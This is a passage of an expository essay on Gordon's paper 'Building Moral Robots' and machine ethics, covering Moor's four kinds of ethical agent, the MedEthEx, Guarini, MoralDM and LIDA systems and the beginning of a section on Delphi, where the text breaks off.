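# John-Stewart Gordon's "Building Moral Robots": Its Arguments and Its Place in Machine Ethics

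## The paper's question and the field it addresses

*Building Moral Robots* (2020) is a paper by the philosopher John-Stewart Gordon about the mistakes that programmers, roboticists and AI researchers make when they try to build machines that make moral decisions. Gordon attributes these mistakes to a general lack of ethical knowledge. Some are what he calls rookie mistakes, which come from not knowing ethics and which teaching could correct. Others arise from peer disagreement. Ethicists who are equally informed and competent defend rival theories, so a programmer who asks them for the right one gets several answers. Gordon advises prohibiting certain immoral actions and drawing on several ethical theories, rather than one, for the problems that remain.

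The paper appeared online in *Science and Engineering Ethics* on 30 January 2019 and in print in February 2020 (volume 26, pages 141–157). Gordon wrote it at Vytautas Magnus University in Kaunas, Lithuania. He has also written on the moral status of robots, for instance in "What do we owe to intelligent robots?" (2020).

### Machine ethics and Moor's four kinds of agent

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines whose decisions are morally acceptable, and whether to make them at all. It is the smaller branch of AI ethics; the larger branch concerns how human developers should behave (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019, *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*). *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) traces the name to a 1987 magazine article by Mitchell Waldrop. A moral machine, or artificial moral agent, is a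 robot or program that takes moral considerations into account when it decides.

That definition covers very different devices. Many writers therefore use a scale that James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, set out. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), distinguishes:

- Ethical impact agents, whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
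- Implicit ethical agents, which have ethical considerations in their design, usually to do with safety or security. A cash machine pays out the right amount because its engineers made it do so. It contains no representation of honesty.
- Explicit ethical agents, which identify and process ethical information, work out what to do, and can find a reasonable way through when principles conflict. Moor's example is fictional: the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act.
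- Full ethical agents, which can do all this and also have consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about something) and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard case.

Moor recommends that researchers aim for explicit agents, which are sophisticated enough to matter but not so sophisticated that they might never exist. Gordon's paper lists "full ethical agents" among its five keywords, but the difficulties he describes begin earlier on the scale, as soon as somebody has to choose the principles that an explicit agent will apply. The roboticist Alan Winfield, writing with Poulsen and colleagues in 2019, counted only a handful of minimally ethical explicit agents and saw a "huge gulf" between them and full agents.

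### Where a machine's ethics comes from

A programmer choosing an ethical theory has three main options. According to utilitarianism, the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, counting everyone's well-being equally. According to deontology, some duties and prohibitions bind a person even when breaking them would produce a better result. Virtue ethics starts from character and guides action by considering what an honest, just or compassionate person would do.

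A top-down design gives the machine a theory or a set of principles and has it apply them to cases. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan describe how a utilitarian machine might calculate the expected utility of each option, by multiplying the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results, and then pick the option with the highest sum. A machine based on the ethics of Kant, the best-known deontologist, might take the rule it was about to act on and test whether everyone could adopt that rule without contradiction. Their simplest example is a self-driving car that, when it cannot avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number. They think engineers could probably build a crude version already.

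A bottom-up design leaves out the theory and has the machine learn from examples. A neural network might learn from thousands of situations, each with a verdict from experts or the public, and generalise to new ones, much as other networks learn to recognise cats. Hybrid designs combine given principles with learning. For example, the roboticist Ronald Arkin's design for autonomous weapons includes the rules of war as constraints and an "ethical adaptor" that can tighten those constraints, but not loosen them, based on the results of the weapon's actions.

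Gordon draws the same three-way division in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a later article with the philosopher Sven Nyholm in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The article cites page 147 of the paper and illustrates the three types with Guarini's neural network, the program MoralDM and the cognitive model LIDA.

Builders have to make a moral choice whichever design they use. In a top-down design, they have to pick a moral theory. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of existing systems, warns that a machine with only one theory may fail to cover human morality, so users may not accept it. Builders who work bottom-up have to choose the people whose verdicts count as correct. According to the same survey, anyone who draws on ordinary people's moral views has to decide whose values to include, how to find out what they are, and how to combine them.

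### The argument in steps

The paper's abstract gives the outline of the argument. Pär Segerdahl's *What is a moral machine?* (2020), a post on the blog of the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics, supplies some of the examples. Together they yield these steps:

1. Whether ethics is "computable" turns on what programmers take ethics to be, and on how well they grasp its problems and methods.
2. Programmers and researchers generally lack this knowledge, so they face at least two types of problem.
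3. They make rookie mistakes. One is to take certain famous principles of bioethics for the whole of ethics. Another, in Segerdahl's summary, is to think that a computer can become moral by analysing individual cases, as if morality were something to discover by observation. Ethical knowledge would cure such errors.
4. They also run into peer disagreement, for which no easy solution is available.
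5. A machine that relies on one contested theory acquires what Gordon calls a normative bias, a slant towards that theory's answers. Its builders should therefore prohibit certain immoral actions and use a pluralistic method for the rest.

The claim about computability depends on one's view of ethics. Ethics is much easier to compute if it is a matter of adding up utilities than if it takes judgement to see which duty matters most in a given case, and Gordon argues that programmers tend to choose between these views without noticing. More teaching cannot resolve peer disagreement, because the teachers themselves disagree.

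The line between the two types of problem is less clear than the steps suggest. Formosa and Ryan, a philosopher and a computer scientist who know the alternatives, treat learning from cases as one of the main approaches in the field. If informed people defend some version of it, calling it a rookie mistake means taking a side in a disagreement among peers.

### Whether to build moral machines at all

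Gordon takes the project of building moral machines as given, and none of these steps is a reason to pursue it. Segerdahl notes that the paper does not set out to discuss the idea itself, and finds its advice wise but remains uneasy. People speak of ethical investment funds without any sense of mystery, but talk of moral machines sometimes sounds as if a centaur, half human and half machine, were about to appear. Segerdahl also observes that ethicists who cannot agree on the right theory still seem to agree that a theory determines what a moral decision is, as grammar determines what a grammatical sentence is.

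The year before Gordon's paper came out, van Wynsberghe and Robbins attacked the project of building moral machines in the same journal. They say that machine ethicists give six reasons for it, but they discuss seven: moral machines are inevitable, they would prevent harm, complex robots need moral competence, the public would trust moral machines more, these machines would stop people from misusing robots, they would reason better than humans, and building them would improve our understanding of morality.

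In response to the claim that moral machines are inevitable, van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. Corti, for example, is a program that listens to emergency calls and estimates from the caller's breathing and speech whether a heart attack is likely. Lives depend on it, but the human operator decides. Formosa and Ryan agree that Corti and toasters have no moral role, but they deny that this holds for machines generally, since a self-driving car in an emergency has no time to consult anyone.

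Much of the dispute is about whether safety is enough. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would treat robots like lift doors and lawn mowers, which have sensors and guards but no moral reasoning. They would call the robots "safe" because the word "moral" invites people to believe that the machine cares about them. Formosa and Ryan answer with situations that safety does not settle. Someone may come to harm unless the machine acts, a triage robot may have too little medicine for everyone who needs it, or a patient may refuse a drug, so that safety conflicts with autonomy.

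These cases show that "make it safe" is an incomplete instruction, but they don't by themselves show that the robot has to do the moral reasoning. A hospital could set the order of priority beforehand and have the robot follow it, which would make the robot much like Moor's cash machine. Formosa and Ryan concede that the line between implicit and explicit agents is unclear in places, and their reply is strongest where situations vary too much for a fixed rule.

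Van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend confining complex machines. AlphaGo's designers cannot predict its next move in the board game Go, but this is harmless because the program can affect only the game. Self-driving cars are harder to confine. Formosa and Ryan argue that keeping them to special zones would leave people everywhere else exposed to more dangerous human drivers.

Some of the other reasons have little support even among machine ethicists. Formosa and Ryan conclude that considerations of trust give no reason for or against moral machines as such. In the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, the philosopher Erica Neely thinks preventing misuse is a bad reason, since almost any object can be misused. Winfield adds there that changing less than one line of code turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one, so moral machines create their own risk of misuse.

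Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that the appeal to superior moral reasoning presupposes a known standard of moral truth, and that people who hand over their moral decisions may lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan reply that a car could weigh moral considerations in the split second when a human driver can only react. That is a real advantage, but whether the car would weigh them well depends on which considerations its builders put in, so Gordon's problem applies here too.

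Peer disagreement can also be used to argue against building moral machines at all. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins cite the philosopher Ryan Tonkens for the view that the project is moot because universal agreement on a moral theory is impossible. Formosa and Ryan point out that all plausible theories condemn killing people for fun, and that humans regularly make hard choices despite disagreement. Susan and Michael Anderson, who build such machines, are more cautious. In the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, they say that a machine should not work autonomously where there is no consensus on what it ought to do. Gordon is closer to Formosa and Ryan, because he looks for prohibitions that the rival theories share.

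Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude that the burden of proof lies with machine ethicists, and they call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. The contributors to the reply answer separately and agree on little except that the research is worthwhile. Winfield, for example, doubts the wisdom of using such machines in the real world.

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, raises a more basic objection. In his opening thought experiment, Adam must decide whether doctors should go on treating his comatose father, whose organs could save three other people. He consults an app that very accurately reproduces the advice a panel of ethicists would give, follows it, and sleeps well. Sparrow expects most readers to see this as a caricature of moral thinking, though nobody objects to using an app to calculate mortgage interest. Drawing on the philosopher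 Raimond Gaita, Sparrow concludes that a moral dilemma belongs to the particular person who faces it, and that moral advice gets its weight partly from the life of the person who gives it, whereas a machine has no such life and cannot feel remorse.

The example is a strong argument against handing one's own decisions to a machine. It is a weaker argument against explicit agents in Moor's sense, because nobody has to claim that they feel remorse. Fabio Fossa makes a similar point against van Wynsberghe and Robbins in the reply by Poulsen and colleagues. He says they assume that a moral machine must be the same sort of thing as a human moral agent, when it could be a tool that works within morally significant constraints. Sparrow could accept such tools but would refuse to call them moral, since on this view human beings do all the ethics.

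### Gordon's advice if the sceptics are right

If they are, the people Gordon addresses need the advice at least as much, because designers and users face the dilemmas themselves and are responsible for the results. An engineer who writes the priority rule for a triage robot can still mistake a few bioethical principles for all of ethics, and will find that ethicists disagree about the rule.

The prohibitions remain almost unchanged, as limits that engineers build into an implicit agent. *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* sets a similar minimum, that all robots and AI systems should be implicit ethical agents. The pluralism has to change more, because in Segerdahl's account the robot itself has leeway to balance the various theories. If machines cannot do ethics, the design team must do that balancing before the robot is put into use.

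Teaching looks less promising if, as Sparrow argues, there is no such thing as ethical expertise. Sparrow remarks that the key principles of ethics would fit on a short handout, and that reading it would not make anyone good. Yet Sparrow also complains of countless panels on AI and ethics where nobody else had formally studied the subject, and grants that theory can help a person frame a dilemma. Gordon hopes for more from ethical education, but even this would be enough to teach a programmer that bioethical principles are not the only option.

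## Principles and learned cases: the Andersons' medical adviser and Guarini's neural network

The bioethical principles that a newcomer might mistake for the whole of ethics come from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress first published in 1979. Under their approach, principlism, a doctor with a hard case weighs four principles: respect for autonomy (patients make their own decisions), beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm) and justice (share benefits and burdens fairly). Each principle is prima facie, meaning it holds unless a stronger one overrides it in that case.

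Principlism dominated bioethics for decades. *AI Ethics beyond Principles* (2025) recounts how, in the early 1990s, defenders of principlism argued with philosophers who wanted a full moral theory and with supporters of casuistry, which decides new cases by comparing them with settled ones. The philosophers Clouser and Gert called the four principles "names for a collection of sometimes superficially related matters". They complained that nothing connects the principles, so doctors don't get the guidance they need when two principles conflict.

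Annoni (2026) agrees with Gert and colleagues that principlism has no theoretical foundation, but denies that their alternative, an account of the morality common to everyone, is enough for medicine. Doctors also have duties that come with their role, and Annoni thinks principlism may help to spell these out. A programmer who equates ethics with the four principles has therefore picked one approach that is still contested and was written for hospitals.

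### A program built on the four principles

MedEthEx, a medical ethics adviser by Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen, is a moral machine based on principlism. Neither the abstract of *Building Moral Robots* nor Segerdahl's summary mentions it, so it is unclear whether Gordon's criticism was aimed at it.

According to Keats, in *Designing a Moral Machine*, the project began around the turn of the millennium, when the philosopher Susan Anderson wondered whether there is a way to rank competing moral obligations and put the problem to her husband Michael, a computer scientist. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) report in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* that they first wrote Jeremy, a utilitarian program that works from rough estimates of each person's pleasure or displeasure (from +2 to −2) and its likelihood (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). They wanted something better because utilitarianism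 can permit killing one person to save five.

They then turned to W. D. Ross, who in 1930 listed seven prima facie duties: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, non-maleficence and self-improvement. Ross left conflicts between the duties to intuition, but the team wanted a procedure for resolving them. For a first attempt they chose Beauchamp and Childress's list of four duties, partly because four are easier to handle than seven and partly because biomedical ethicists agree more often than other applied ethicists do. One team member also had a background in biomedical ethics. However, the shorter list has no separate principles for keeping promises, making amends or returning favours.

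### From four judged cases to a rule

MedEthEx advises on a single dilemma. When a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended, should the worker try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision as final? The dilemma does not involve justice, which leaves three duties to consider.

Each option gets a score for each duty, on a scale from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (maximal satisfaction). For non-maleficence, +2 means that the option will probably prevent severe harm, and −2 that it will probably lead to severe harm that the worker could have prevented. The scores for beneficence similarly measure the effect on the patient's quality of life. For autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting scores +2 if the worker believes that the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if not. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands enough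 and is free from outside pressure and from inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

The team trained the program on four cases. The table lists scores for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order, and its last column gives the correct option's scores minus the other option's.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Correct option | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
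| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| A drug that only eases symptoms, because of a false rumour | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would give a few more months, because of a belief that the cancer is gone | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
| Safe surgery on a disfiguring facial growth, because of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

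The verdicts came from a book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the team's own ethicist. Swapping the two options in each case gave four negative examples. The team then used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for logical conditions covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The search produced four conditions. One option is preferable to another if its scores minus the other's satisfy at least one of these:

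- autonomy is at least +3;
- non-maleficence is at least −1, beneficence at least −3 and autonomy at least −1;
- non-maleficence is at least +1 and autonomy at least −2;
- beneficence is at least +3 and autonomy at least −2.

Under the Andersons' rule, a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve any violation of non-maleficence or a severe violation of beneficence.

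In the antibiotic case, accepting the refusal is 4 points behind on both non-maleficence and beneficence, but 3 points ahead on autonomy. That satisfies the first condition, so the program advises the worker to let the patient refuse, even though the patient will probably die. If the same patient refuses because of a false rumour, accepting scores +1 for autonomy instead of +2. Its lead shrinks to 2, and it no longer satisfies any of the conditions. Trying again is 4 points ahead on non-maleficence and 2 behind on autonomy, which satisfies the third condition, so the program advises the worker to try again. The advice is reversed by a single point, which depends on a person's judgement of the patient's state of mind.

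Anderson and colleagues say that giving each duty a fixed weight would not capture how the duties relate, and their own cases support this. Let the weights be *n*, *b* and *a*, all positive. The antibiotic case requires 3*a* to be greater than 4*n* + 4*b*, so *a* must be greater than *n* + *b*. The chemotherapy case requires 2*n* + 2*b* to be greater than 2*a*, so *a* must also be less than *n* + *b*, which is impossible. Full autonomy works like a threshold in these verdicts, because once a patient reaches it, no amount of harm or lost benefit to that patient justifies another attempt at persuasion.

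The dilemma has only 18 possible cases, since there are three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy. The rule covers the 14 that the team had kept out of training, but this is less impressive than it sounds. The rule's first condition covers the nine fully autonomous refusals, the second adds two cases, the third six and the fourth one. The training set contained an example from each of these groups, which is why four cases were enough. Without the facial growth case, nothing in the training set would have led the program to challenge a refusal where a great benefit but no harm was at stake. Choosing the four cases therefore took some understanding of the dilemma.

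The team also took the result to support Ross, because the rule treats harm as more serious than the loss of a benefit. But the program got that asymmetry from the ethicists' verdicts, so the result is hardly independent evidence that the ethicists were right. It is easier to accept the Andersons' claim, in the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, that such work can bring out principles implicit in ethicists' judgements and force ethicists to examine inconsistencies.

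The makers of MedEthEx built it on principlism but did not regard that theory as the whole of ethics. They considered two other theories first, chose principlism for practical reasons, and expected law, business and journalism each to need its own set of duties. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*, which describes a later adviser for health care, similarly justifies using the four principles on the grounds that they supply decision factors that recur across cases and translate well into machine-readable values. The rookie mistake would be to copy the same four principles into the software of a car or a bank without asking whether they fit.

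MedEthEx doesn't quite make the second rookie mistake either, although it learns from cases. Each case comes with an ethicist's verdict, and Anderson and colleagues say that the system can learn a principle only as far as the experts agree on the answers.

### A network for killing and letting die

Marcello Guarini's neural network is a better test of the idea that a machine can become moral by analysing cases, because it starts without a list of duties. In 2006 Guarini, a philosopher, trained a network on cases in which someone kills a person or lets a person die. The cases differed in motives and consequences, and each was labelled acceptable or unacceptable. Guarini used a simple recurrent network, which takes in a description piece by piece and carries forward information from the earlier pieces. After training, the network gave plausible verdicts on a variety of new cases.

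Calling the verdicts "plausible" means only that they look reasonable to people who already have views about killing. The result therefore shows that a network can extend a pattern of judgement to new cases, but it does not show that the pattern was a good one.

Guarini was interested in the dispute in moral philosophy over whether moral judgement depends on general principles. Particularists such as Jonathan Dancy doubt that it does, and a network that sorts cases without any written rule seems to support their view. Guarini concluded that particularists have some legitimate insights but may underestimate the role of principles. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he uses further networks of the same type to question Dancy's suggestion that such networks show how people could classify situations without principles.

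Guarini's network has no way to revise the verdicts it was trained on. Suppose the training set marks killing an attacker in self-defence as acceptable, but letting an attacker die in self-defence as unacceptable. The two cases differ in a single feature. A person comparing them will ask whether that feature can justify opposite verdicts, decide that it can't, and reclassify one of the cases. This requires at least a rough principle about which differences matter, and the network has only its training verdicts. Its builder can correct a label and retrain it, but then the builder has done the moral thinking. Guarini argued that leaving out the ability to revise the first verdicts assumes that the designer was perfect, both morally and as an engineer.

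In their Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, Gordon and Nyholm class this network as casuistry and trace the reclassification problem to inadequate reflection and an inexact representation of the situation. MedEthEx also represents situations inexactly, since it gives the same advice for two refusals with the same six scores, however different the patients are. Gordon and Nyholm add that Guarini himself admits that casuistry alone is insufficient for machine ethics.

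One advantage of the Andersons' rule is that anyone can read it and object to it. In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an interview with the couple, Michael Anderson stresses that deep learning systems, by contrast, are black boxes trained on data that nobody has vetted. He finds it hard to see how anyone could guarantee their ethical behaviour.

### Whose expertise was missing?

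Gordon attributes these mistakes to non-ethicists' lack of ethical expertise, but that explanation fits the two systems badly. Susan Anderson is a professor of philosophy who has worked on biomedical ethics, and Guarini is also a philosopher. Their designs may have flaws, but neither philosopher chose a design out of ignorance of the alternatives.

Colin Allen is a less clear case. Allen wrote *Moral Machines*, one of the field's standard books, with Wendell Wallach, but exclaims in the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, "I am not an ethicist!" Allen is a philosopher of science and of mind who had worked mostly on animal cognition and had taken postgraduate courses in computer science. When an artificial intelligence journal invited Allen to write an article, Allen chose machine morality as the topic and first went to see Gary Varner, an ethicist colleague, who became the co-author.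 Philosophers can therefore be "non-ethicists" too, and by working with an ethicist Allen did what Gordon recommends.

Gordon's diagnosis fits some computer scientists better. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) criticises Jiang and colleagues for writing that applying ethical theories to complex real situations is "arbitrary and simplistic". The critics see this as disregard for other people's expertise, and they recommend that such research teams include members who can speak with authority about ethics. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* identifies a different gap. It calls for builders to combine ethical theory with the ethics that experts in the relevant domain accept, and finds that most existing work doesn't. In medicine, a moral philosopher without clinical experience would not be much help in identifying the ethics that practitioners accept.

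Segerdahl worries that an expert who is sure that a moral machine is simply one that follows an accepted theory can silence questions that people need time to think about, such as whether machines make decisions in the same sense as humans do. The MedEthEx team's approach gives this worry some support. They adopted what they call an action-based approach, in which a theory specifies what to do in each dilemma, and noted that it "lends itself to machine implementation". They passed over approaches that do not clearly specify the correct action. That choice takes expertise to make well, but it also leaves out much of what makes people doubt that ethics is computable.

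### Capture by engineers and by philosophers

Stenseke (2022), in *Interdisciplinary Confusion and Resolution in the Context of Moral Machines*, uses the term "disciplinary capture" for joint work in which one field's standards and methods crowd out another's. Where engineers dominate, the likely result is "computational simplification", which reduces moral life to things that a program can measure and maximise, because computer scientists are usually expected to produce a working system and experiments on it. Stenseke points out that 28 of the 50 systems in the survey just mentioned use deontology, consequentialism (the family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs) or both, and he does not think this is a coincidence. A duty of the form "if X, do Y" resembles a line of code, and a utility resembles the reward that a learning program maximises.

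Philosophers can capture a project too. They may bring in concepts, such as consciousness, that nobody can translate into instructions for a machine. Stenseke calls this conceptual obfuscation. They may also act as gatekeepers, arguing that a machine cannot be moral because it lacks some quality that cannot be computed. Stenseke cites Sparrow here, but the gatekeeper label is a little unfair, since Sparrow's argument may be correct whatever its effect on collaboration.

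Gordon expects ethical knowledge to cure rookie mistakes, and Stenseke's account gives a reason to doubt it. An engineer may know perfectly well that the four principles are not the whole of ethics and simplify anyway, because the project has to end with something that runs. What Stenseke proposes is a list of ten topics on which collaborators state their assumptions before they start. One of them is autonomy, which to a Kantian means giving oneself the moral law and to an AI researcher means operating without human supervision. (In MedEthEx it has a third meaning, a patient's right to decide.)

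### What the ethicist does in a design team

In the 2021 interview, Susan Anderson says she thinks that applied ethicists who know the domain should generally help to work out a machine's principles, because they "have an expertise that others lack". She has come to accept a role for public opinion on driverless cars, because letting the majority decide how a car should behave in a fatal emergency might persuade people to accept a technology that would save lives overall. Anderson and Anderson's earlier paper, *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, relied only on a consensus of ethicists.

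More recent work includes more people in the ethical work. Writing as an ethicist, Sedlakova (2026) argues in *What ethical AI and robots could mean* that this work should start from a specific use, such as psychotherapy, and from the values that people in that practice already expect, such as trust and honesty. The ethicist clarifies the concepts, asks how their meaning changes when people apply them to a machine, and sets out the trade-offs between values. Engineers explain what the system does, and therapists know which interactions help patients. Patients and the public have a say because the system is for them.

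Sedlakova expects the disciplines to disagree. For example, engineers may treat fairness or trust as measurable properties of a system, while ethicists see them as dependent on social practices and expectations. She advises using such disagreements to begin a joint inquiry, in which ethicists also learn, rather than forcing a consensus. In a doctoral thesis, Stenseke also argues for starting from the human practice in which a machine will operate, and sees problems in using normative ethics to design moral machines. Both positions fit less well with Segerdahl's summary of Gordon, in which engineers consult the experts to avoid mistakes.

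Gordon could answer that the philosophers in these examples support his diagnosis. Guarini knew the debate about principles, so he saw and pointed out what his network lacked. The Andersons knew that their four principles were a choice, and Allen knew enough to look for an ethicist. A rookie might have built the same systems and believed they were complete, so the mistake lies in what builders believe about their machines. This is a good reply, and it explains why teaching should help. But it also means that nobody can tell from a machine alone whether its builder made a rookie mistake, and that an engineer who has learned better may still build the same machine, for the reasons Stenseke gives. Ethical education is more likely to change what builders claim for their systems and where they are willing to use them than how they design them.

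## Copying human moral decisions: MoralDM, LIDA and Delphi

Builders also claim too much for a machine when they present a description of human judgement as a guide to what is right. Descriptive ethics is concerned with how people make moral decisions, and normative ethics with how they ought to act. Even if a system reproduces human decisions accurately, those decisions may be wrong. In their Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, Gordon and Nyholm object that two well-known systems, MoralDM and LIDA, are at best descriptive.

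The objection rests on the is–ought gap. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) adopts a modest version of it, on which no valid argument leads from purely non-normative premises to a normative conclusion. That many people find deception unethical is a fact about people, and it doesn't entail that deception is unethical, which is a claim about how they should behave. The inference needs a further premise, for instance that the many are right about such things, and another survey can't supply it.

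### MoralDM: utility until a sacred value is at stake

*An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) presents MoralDM, a system built to model psychologists' findings about moral decisions. People often weigh consequences, but when a choice involves a sacred value, which their community refuses to trade against anything else, they care more about the nature of the act than about its results. They also tend to prefer doing nothing in these cases.

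One of the test scenarios concerns a convoy taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Ordering it to a second, larger camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. MoralDM handles the case as follows:

1. A language program turns a simplified English version of the story into logical statements, with some human help.
2. MoralDM adds up the consequences. Diverting the convoy scores 1,000 − 100 = 900, and doing nothing scores −900.
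3. It checks for sacred values. Without one, it would choose the higher score and divert the convoy. Here the order would cause deaths, which violates a sacred value.
4. It therefore compares the scores more coarsely. A parameter *k*, between 0 and 1, sets how large a difference the program ignores, and the sacred value raises *k* from 0 to 1. MoralDM now treats the two scores as close.
5. When the scores are close, it chooses the option that does not violate the sacred value, so it leaves the convoy alone.

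The psychologists' subjects tended to do the same. But if the scores still differ by an order of magnitude, MoralDM goes back to choosing the option with the higher score, despite the sacred value.

The formulas in the paper do not produce this result. They treat two scores as close if they differ by at most *k* times the larger absolute value. Here the difference is 1,800 and the larger absolute value is 900, so no *k* up to 1 makes the scores close. Either the paper misprints a rule or it omits one that the program uses.

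MoralDM also reasons by analogy. It compares the structure of a new case with every case it has already solved, keeps the ones that are similar enough, and picks the option that most of them support. In an earlier case, moving road-safety funds to another area would have saved 200 lives there and lost 50 in the first area, and the program had decided not to move them. It matches that inaction to leaving the convoy alone. If analogy and rules disagree, the rules win. (*Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, a later paper on an extension of the program, points out that comparing each case with all known cases becomes unworkable as the memory grows.)

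The first experiment used eight scenarios in which most subjects had chosen the option with the lower overall utility. MoralDM matched the subjects' choice in all eight. In a second experiment, it matched their choice in eleven of twelve scenarios. The rules alone produced eight of these matches, partly because the program had no rule stating that Israelis may treat land as a sacred value. Analogy produced the other three. A third experiment varied the number of stored cases. With more cases, analogy gave more correct answers and left fewer scenarios unanswered. The share of wrong answers rose from 18% to 25%, but this change was not statistically significant.

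Gordon and Nyholm praise MoralDM for giving "proper respect" to utilitarianism and deontology and for combining them in a promising way. This praise is generous, because a deontologist thinks some acts are wrong whatever a community believes, whereas MoralDM takes its sacred values from the culture its users want to model. It also switches between utilitarian and deontological reasoning where psychologists found that people switch, and neither theory gives a reason to switch there.

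Their criticism is better founded. They call it "misleading and seriously flawed" to count only decisions that agree with the majority as correct, which is how Dehghani and colleagues scored the program. In the convoy case, 900 more people die under the "correct" answer than under the alternative. That answer may still be right if there is a strong enough duty not to cause deaths, but the subjects' preference doesn't establish that. The psychologists who supplied the scenario called their study "Protected Values and Omission Bias", which suggests that they didn't treat the answers as a moral standard. The scoring also affected what MoralDM learned, because in the first experiment only the decisions that matched the subjects' went into its memory as precedents.

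Dehghani and colleagues mostly describe MoralDM as a model of human thinking. Agreement with human subjects is the right test for such a model, but not for a guide to conduct. A reader could easily mistake MoralDM for a guide to conduct because a later version of the paper, *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision Making* (2011), appeared in a book section headed "Approaches to Machine Ethics".

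### LIDA: moral decisions in a model of the mind

Stan Franklin and his team developed LIDA as a general model of human cognition. In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, Wallach, Franklin and Allen describe how LIDA could make moral decisions with the same mechanisms it uses for any other decision. The model is based on global workspace theory, according to which many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel and compete for attention, and the winner's information becomes available to all the others.

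LIDA repeats a cycle that takes about 300 milliseconds:

1. Detectors pick up signals from the surroundings and from inside the agent, and perceptual memory recognises objects, situations and feelings in them.
2. Small special-purpose programs, called codelets, combine these with memories into a model of the current situation.
3. Other codelets pick out parts of the model, and these parts compete for attention.
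4. LIDA broadcasts the winning part to all its modules. This is its equivalent of consciousness, and it learns from each broadcast.
5. Stored action templates that fit the broadcast become candidates, and LIDA selects one and carries it out.

LIDA's bottom-up element is feelings. It links each positive or negative feeling to the people, things and situations that occur with it, and these links act as the agent's first values. Some of these values may be bad, since negative feelings about outsiders can turn into prejudice. The top-down element is rules, which LIDA keeps in long-term memory and recalls when a situation is new enough to need many cycles of thought.

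Wallach and colleagues illustrate how the two interact with the example of someone who wants to copy an employer's Photoshop software onto a home computer. A codelet proposes copying it, which starts a timer. Because LIDA associates copying with stealing, the proposal calls up the rule "thou shalt not steal". A second codelet objects, and the timer stops and resets. A third supports copying because most of the use would be for work, and the timer starts again. If the timer runs out before another objection, LIDA copies the software. Each restart allows less time, and each codelet weakens whenever its idea reaches consciousness, so the process is unlikely to go on forever. If LIDA applies the rule often enough, the rule becomes a habit, and LIDA links unlicensed copying with negative feelings and no longer proposes it.

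Much of this existed only as a design. LIDA's predecessor, IDA, was a working program that found new postings for US sailors, and parts of LIDA also ran. But Franklin's team had not yet designed the mechanism for learning what to pay attention to, or the codelets for noticing morally relevant facts. LIDA also lacked a theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and intend. Wallach and colleagues therefore report no test of its moral decisions, and say nobody can judge how well it makes them without building and testing the full system.

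One of Gordon and Nyholm's two objections to LIDA is that it may accurately describe how people decide but gives no guidance on how a moral machine should act. Wallach and colleagues had largely conceded this by calling the model "morally neutral". They admit that an agent of this kind might act on strong impulses without considering other people's needs. In the Photoshop case, the outcome depends on how strongly each codelet is activated and how much time is left, and neither measures how good its reasons are.

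The other charge is that Wallach and colleagues have a "somewhat idiosyncratic" understanding of top-down and bottom-up approaches, which does not match how moral philosophers use the terms. Gordon and Nyholm don't explain the mismatch, but they classify their own bottom-up example as casuistry, a method of moral reasoning. For Wallach and colleagues, bottom-up design includes evolution, child development and learning, which can produce behaviour without justifying it. The charge is a fair warning to anyone who reads both literatures, but it is much less serious than the first because changing the terms would not change how LIDA works.

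### Delphi: learning from 1.7 million judgements

Delphi applies the bottom-up idea on a much larger scale. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained Delphi, a language model, on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements that paid online workers made about everyday situations. A user types in a situation and gets a short verdict. Delphi labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. The public demonstration received more than four million queries.

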